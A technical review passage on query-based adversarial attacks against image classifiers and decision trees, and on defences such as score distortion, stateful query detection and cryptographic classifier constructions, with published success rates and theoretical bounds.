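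The survey covered 83 recent papers, examined 20 of them more closely, and compared untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Information about the model helped attackers most. On undefended ImageNet networks, one attack that used only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time and one that used scores 98.5%, about as often as attacks that used the parameters. Knowing the training data and training method added little for attackers who had the parameters, but was very important for those with no access to the model. Three transfer attacks with this knowledge succeeded between 72% and 93% of the time, though a fourth succeeded only 19% of the time. None of the 83 papers used information about a defence, so the survey could not measure its value.

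The evidence for these rankings is weak because the survey compared previously published results. The attacks used different norms, perturbation limits and target networks, so a gap between two success rates may have nothing to do with what the attackers knew. On CIFAR-10, for instance, a transfer attack with unrelated data succeeded 47% of the time and one with the real training data succeeded 93% of the time, but the two attacks used different methods and targeted different networks.

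The same problem affects the survey's most surprising conclusion, that transfer attacks may be almost as strong as white-box ones. On defended CIFAR-10 networks, the best transfer attack scored 0.167 and two white-box attacks scored 0.163 and 0.160. But four of the five networks in the transfer test had a defence based on adversarial examples from other models. On the fifth, which had standard adversarial training, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The two white-box attacks were tested on a different set of networks and raised the error rate to about 42%.

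The survey also ranks attacks by success rather than by number of queries, so its finding that labels are enough doesn't show how many queries an attack needs. The game tracks how many queries the attacker has left, but a flagged query reduces that number by no more than an accepted one does.

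## Can a service defend itself against an attacker who only sends queries?

A service can make query attacks slower and easier to notice. But the defences tested so far leave some attacks unaffected, make the service worse for honest users, or both.

### Why a classifier is easier to search than a cipher

A good cipher gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs. Even if two messages differ by only one bit, their ciphertexts look as different as those of any other two messages, so one ciphertext gives a codebreaker no hint about the other. A useful classifier, by contrast, has to give similar scores to similar inputs, so two photographs of the same cat that differ only by a little noise should both get the label "cat". *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) formalizes this property by requiring that any two inputs at most δ apart get scores that differ by less than ε for every class.

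Query attacks rely on this regularity, whether they measure the slope of a score or find the boundary by halving.

An attacker searching through queries needs answers that reveal partial progress. A cipher alone doesn't give such answers, but a badly designed protocol around it can, just as a classifier can. In the padding oracle attack, for example, the receiver's error reports show when a single byte is right.

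Regularity can also protect a classifier. If the classifier gives the same label to every input within the perturbation limit of a photograph, that photograph has no adversarial example. The attacks succeed because ordinary networks are regular enough to search but not regular enough to label every nearby input correctly.

A service also only needs to answer normally for the kinds of input that honest users send. Quiring and colleagues used this to protect a simple watermark. Their detector answered normally if an image was close to plausible versions of the marked image, such as brighter, noisier or compressed copies. Otherwise it answered at random. The Blind Newton attack starts from an implausible image, for example one with many pixels turned grey, so it received random answers.

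In tests on 50 greyscale images, this defence worked only with a well-chosen limit on the distance from the plausible versions. With such a limit, the watermark survived and the attack badly damaged the images. The attack succeeded when the limit was looser, and a tighter limit risked false alarms. The same rule would probably do little against Square Attack, because its queries all stay within a small perturbation of a real photograph.

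Watermark designers also tried to make the boundary irregular, with random answers or a fractal shape. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues) reports that attackers easily overcame both, and that such boundaries usually made the detector less accurate.

### Hiding or distorting the scores

A service can return only the label, without any scores. Honest users then lose the confidence information, but an attacker needs only a few times as many queries for an easy untargeted attack. Hiding the scores helps more against targeted attacks, which are still difficult with labels alone. Rounding the scores is a milder defence that hides only the effect of small changes to the input.

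The service can also add random noise to each image before classifying it, so that the scores no longer reliably show whether a small change helped the attacker. The noise also makes the classifier mislabel some images from honest users.

Other defences alter the margin between the top score and the next highest after the network has computed the scores, without changing which class comes first. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals and, in its simplest version, reverses the direction within each one. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 4.0 becomes 2.0, and a true margin of 3.9 becomes 2.1. An attacker who is reducing the true margin therefore sees the reported margin rise.

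Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense makes the reported margin jump between two branches. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower one. With their settings, true margins of 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 become 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. An attacker who sees 0.60 is likely to reject the next two images, although both are closer to the decision boundary.

Fu and colleagues tested these defences with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network had labelled correctly. They allowed 2,500 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. They also tried three versions of the attack adapted to such defences. The table shows the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50, and its last column gives the lowest accuracy across all four versions.

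| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

When there was no attack, the weaker noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on the three networks tested, and the stronger noise lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3. The other defences changed no labels, but they made the scores less useful. The Dashed Line Defense can move the margin by up to 6, so a user cannot tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

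The Dashed Line Defense might do worse than 60.9% against an attack that could cope with it and still be strong in general. The version of the attack that damaged it most was weak even against the undefended network, which kept an accuracy of 58.1%.

Fu and colleagues also proved a bound for a version of their defence that chooses the branch at random. An ordinary attacker with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most

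p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

where p is the chance of the upper branch, τ is the length of an interval, and ε limits how much one step can change the true margin. The brackets mean rounding down. If p is ½, τ is 6 and ε is 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048. But it requires small steps and an original margin of at least τ. Square Attack takes large steps, and it fooled the randomised version on about 30% of the images.

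None of these changes to the scores affects a label-only attack. A defence that never changes a label does not reduce accuracy, but for the same reason it does not move the decision boundary. Input noise can change labels near the boundary, which makes a label-only search harder, but it also causes mistakes on images from honest users.

### Looking for queries on a line

A service can also leave its answers unchanged and look for signs of an attack in the queries. The BOWS organisers limited only how many queries each address could send. A stateful defence stores past queries and compares them.

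Tondi and colleagues built a detector that looks for line searches, in which an attacker halves the line between two images and each new image is a blend of those two. Blends stand out because the halfway blend of two unrelated images has a correlation of about 0.7 with each, while two unrelated signals of 400 random numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.05.

In a test on artificial signals of this length, the detector could find three queries on a line among 297 unrelated ones. In theory, three such queries are enough for detection unless the number of unrelated queries grows exponentially with the length of the signal. An attacker can still hide by spreading the search over very many queries, but this makes the attack much slower.

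The evidence on photographs is weaker. Tondi and colleagues measured how much the detector's readings differed between attacks and honest queries, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 0.69 for no overlap. One version of the detector reached 0.15 on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 on blocks of 64 by 64. Detection should be easier on full-size photographs, because having more pixels makes it easier to tell blends from unrelated images. The detector would miss attacks that don't search along a line, including Square Attack.

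### Counting queries near the boundary

Quiring and colleagues applied another defence from watermarking to protect decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests on their features, and each sequence of results ends at a leaf. An attacker can copy the tree by finding the boundaries of every leaf, which takes many queries close to those boundaries.

The defence draws a narrow margin along the boundaries of each leaf and calculates what share of the leaf's queries falls inside the margin. If the average share over all the leaves exceeds 30%, the service blocks the user. The table shows how far the attack got on five small data sets.

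| Data set | Queries to copy the whole tree | Queries before blocking | Leaves copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

Honest queries from the test data never raised the average share above 20%, so there were no false alarms. The service could also respond to a detected attack with random answers instead of blocking the attacker. The search then kept finding boundaries that did not exist, and the researchers stopped it after a million queries.

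These experiments concern copying a tree, not fooling an image classifier. A defender can read a tree's boundaries directly from its questions, but usually cannot calculate how far a query is from a deep network's boundary. Two nearly equal top scores do suggest that the query is close. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe a defence that flags accounts with many such queries, but they object that by then the attacker may be close to success.

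### Looking for near-copies

Most attacks on image classifiers send many slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this to build what they believed was the first detector of adversarial examples based on a history of queries. It works as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns each query into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies.
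2. The service stores these numbers for each user.
3. For every new query, the service calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from that user.
4. If the distance is too small, the service raises an alarm. It can then close the account, or wait a while so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused the alarm.

Shifting a picture slightly can change its pixels a lot, so an attacker could use small shifts to disguise queries. The encoder makes this harder. It also means the service doesn't have to store users' pictures.

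The table shows the results of targeted label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Average queries | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NES, adapted to labels | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks caused an alarm about every 51 queries. This is almost the highest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each alarm. If every alarm closes an account, making one adversarial example with the Boundary Attack would use up about 288 accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried attacks designed to avoid detection. The best of them succeeded 76% of the time and caused an average of 97 alarms.

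Storing queries is cheap. At Google's rate limit, one user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. The encoded versions would take up 5.5 GB, which cost at most $0.14 a month to store at the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause an alarm if sent in random order. An honest user who sends 1,000 such images would cause one alarm on average, and the researchers acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. The detector also cannot stop a pure transfer attack, which needs no earlier queries. The researchers recommended adding a form of adversarial training against such attacks, but this made the network less accurate on ordinary images.

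### Telling an attack from a security camera

Two later defences, Blacklight (2022) and PIHA (2023), compare queries using short codes called hashes. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, so small changes often disappear, and computes hashes for short stretches of the image. It flags a query if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier query from any user. PIHA uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay similar when an image changes slightly.

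A harmless client, such as a security camera, can also send many nearly identical pictures. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 queries in each sequence. The table shows how many sequences each defence flagged on ImageNet.

| Defence | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | Noisy copies of one picture | Camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
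| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' defence | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight caught every attack but also flagged nearly every camera. After tuning, it raised no false alarms but missed more than half the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such defences.

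Lee and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by checking more than similarity. Their defence collects similar queries, then checks how the score for the first query's label changes over the sequence. The score tends to drift during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but it varied without a clear trend in the camera frames. The service can run this check even if it shows users only labels, because it still has the scores.

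The defence needed little memory, at most 7.5 MB for the codes and 17.9 MB for the scores on ImageNet. It processed about 30,000 queries in two and a half minutes. In a separate test that mixed attacks with honest queries, 6% of the queries it flagged on ImageNet were honest, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. But a scene that changes steadily, such as a street at dusk, might also make the score drift, so the false-alarm rate could be higher with other cameras.

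Fast attacks may also finish before the defence detects them. It needs at least 15 similar queries to detect an attack, and on ImageNet it detected attacks within 45 on average. DPAttack's median of 39 queries and Square Attack's 11 on ResNet-50 suggest that many easy untargeted attacks would succeed first. Stateful defences are better suited to targeted attacks and attacks on hardened networks, which take far more queries.

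Attackers later defeated stateful defences, including Blacklight, by adapting to them. Lee and colleagues' defence withstood the adapted attack they tried, with up to 50,000 queries per image, but they tested only 20 images from each data set. Fu and colleagues cite two other stateful defences from 2025, one that traces the origins of queries and one that analyses how an attacker updates them.

### A classifier with secret labels

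Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to give image classifiers a cryptographic kind of security proof, in which any successful attack would also solve a problem assumed to be hard. They combined many two-class classifiers and hid what each one had learned:

1. For each small classifier, toss a coin for every class to give it a plus or a minus.
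2. Train the classifier to tell the plus classes from the minus classes, and keep the coin tosses secret.
3. For a new image, collect the answers of all the small classifiers.
4. Return the class whose secret list of signs is closest to these answers. If none is close enough, decline to answer.

Suppose a service uses six small classifiers. The secret signs are + − + + − − for "cat" and − − + − + − for "dog", and the service accepts a class if at most one answer differs from that class's list. The two lists differ in three places, so to turn a cat into a dog, the attacker has to change at least two of those three answers and leave most of the others alone. The attacker sees only the final label and does not know which three answers matter.

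The proof assumes that an attacker who cannot query a small classifier has no perturbation that works for almost all possible coin tosses. Any permitted perturbation must fail noticeably often. Shi and colleagues proved that if an attack beats the whole system with probability ε, its perturbation fails against a single hidden classifier with a probability below

2 × (r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M))

where M is the number of small classifiers and r is roughly the share of answers that may differ. With 1,000 small classifiers and r = 0.01, an attack that beats the system half the time must change a single hidden classifier's answer more than 94% of the time. The assumption is meant to exclude this.

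In the same example, the service would decline to classify an ordinary image unless about 99% of the small classifiers agreed with the list for its class. Raising r would let the service classify more ordinary images but weaken the security guarantee. The service would also have to run 1,000 networks for every query. In the experiments, settings that improved security also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

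The assumption is about image classifiers, so the long record of failed attempts to factor large numbers does not support it. Shi and colleagues tested it with perturbations made on ordinary networks. On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, attacks on even the most vulnerable pair of classes succeeded only 14% of the time on average. On CIFAR-10, the assumption failed when the attacker tried to get images of cats, deer or dogs classified as frogs. Even if the assumption held in every such test, that would not establish it, because a different method might find better perturbations.

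The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answers. This excludes even a simple binary search and nearly all attacks on image classifiers. In an experiment, the system withstood one substitute attack that adapted its queries over several rounds, but this does not guarantee that it would withstand other adaptive attacks. The theorem therefore does not show that any deployed image model is secure against query attacks.

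### When a robust classifier is hard to learn

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to show that a defender may be unable to learn a robust classifier efficiently even when one exists. Its example uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient procedure can distinguish from a truly random one.

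The classifier has to tell the pseudorandom generator's strings from truly random ones. Each string comes with an extra bit that indicates which kind it is. A learner can classify every ordinary example correctly by reading that bit, but an attacker can then fool the classifier by changing it. A robust classifier has to tell the strings apart using the rest of their bits, which the generator is designed to prevent.

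A robust classifier still exists, because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. With a 100-bit seed and 200-bit strings, it can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200, so a random string is very unlikely to be one of its outputs, or even close to one. The generator in the proof also has a secret key, a pair of primes, that lets the key's owner recognise its outputs efficiently.

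The argument from regularity does not extend to this case. The robust classifier gives neighbouring inputs the same answer, as a useful classifier should, but no efficient learner can find it from examples. This conclusion relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which concerns recognising squares. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem also uses this assumption.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found and fixed a weakness in the example. Even with the secret key, the efficient classifier can handle only a small, fixed number of changed bits, because it has to try every possible set of changes. A 1,000-bit string can have three bits changed in about 166 million ways and five in about 8 trillion. They added an error-correcting code, which uses redundancy to recover the original after some bits change.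 Their classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, and the proof needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist.

Neither example shows that photographs are this hard to classify robustly, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their strict sense, would provide a one-way function. They would be surprised if an ordinary image task did so, and suggest that researchers may not have found the right training method yet. A service also can't use the constructed examples to work out how many queries it can safely answer, because the attacker in them already knows which bit to change.

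In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that every learnable classification task has an attack that works against every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, a defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power than the defender, or both. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so a party with 10^12 operations would face opponents with about a million.

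The guarantees are weak. In one example, the attack has to make defenders wrong on only 10% of its inputs. The defence may be wrong on up to 25% of an attacker's inputs, or on more if it flags those inputs at a rate that differs from normal by 0.00005. The theorem also leaves open whether the attack or the defence is possible for photographs. Gluch and colleagues assume that the defender publishes the whole model, so their result does not measure how much protection a service gains by answering only queries.
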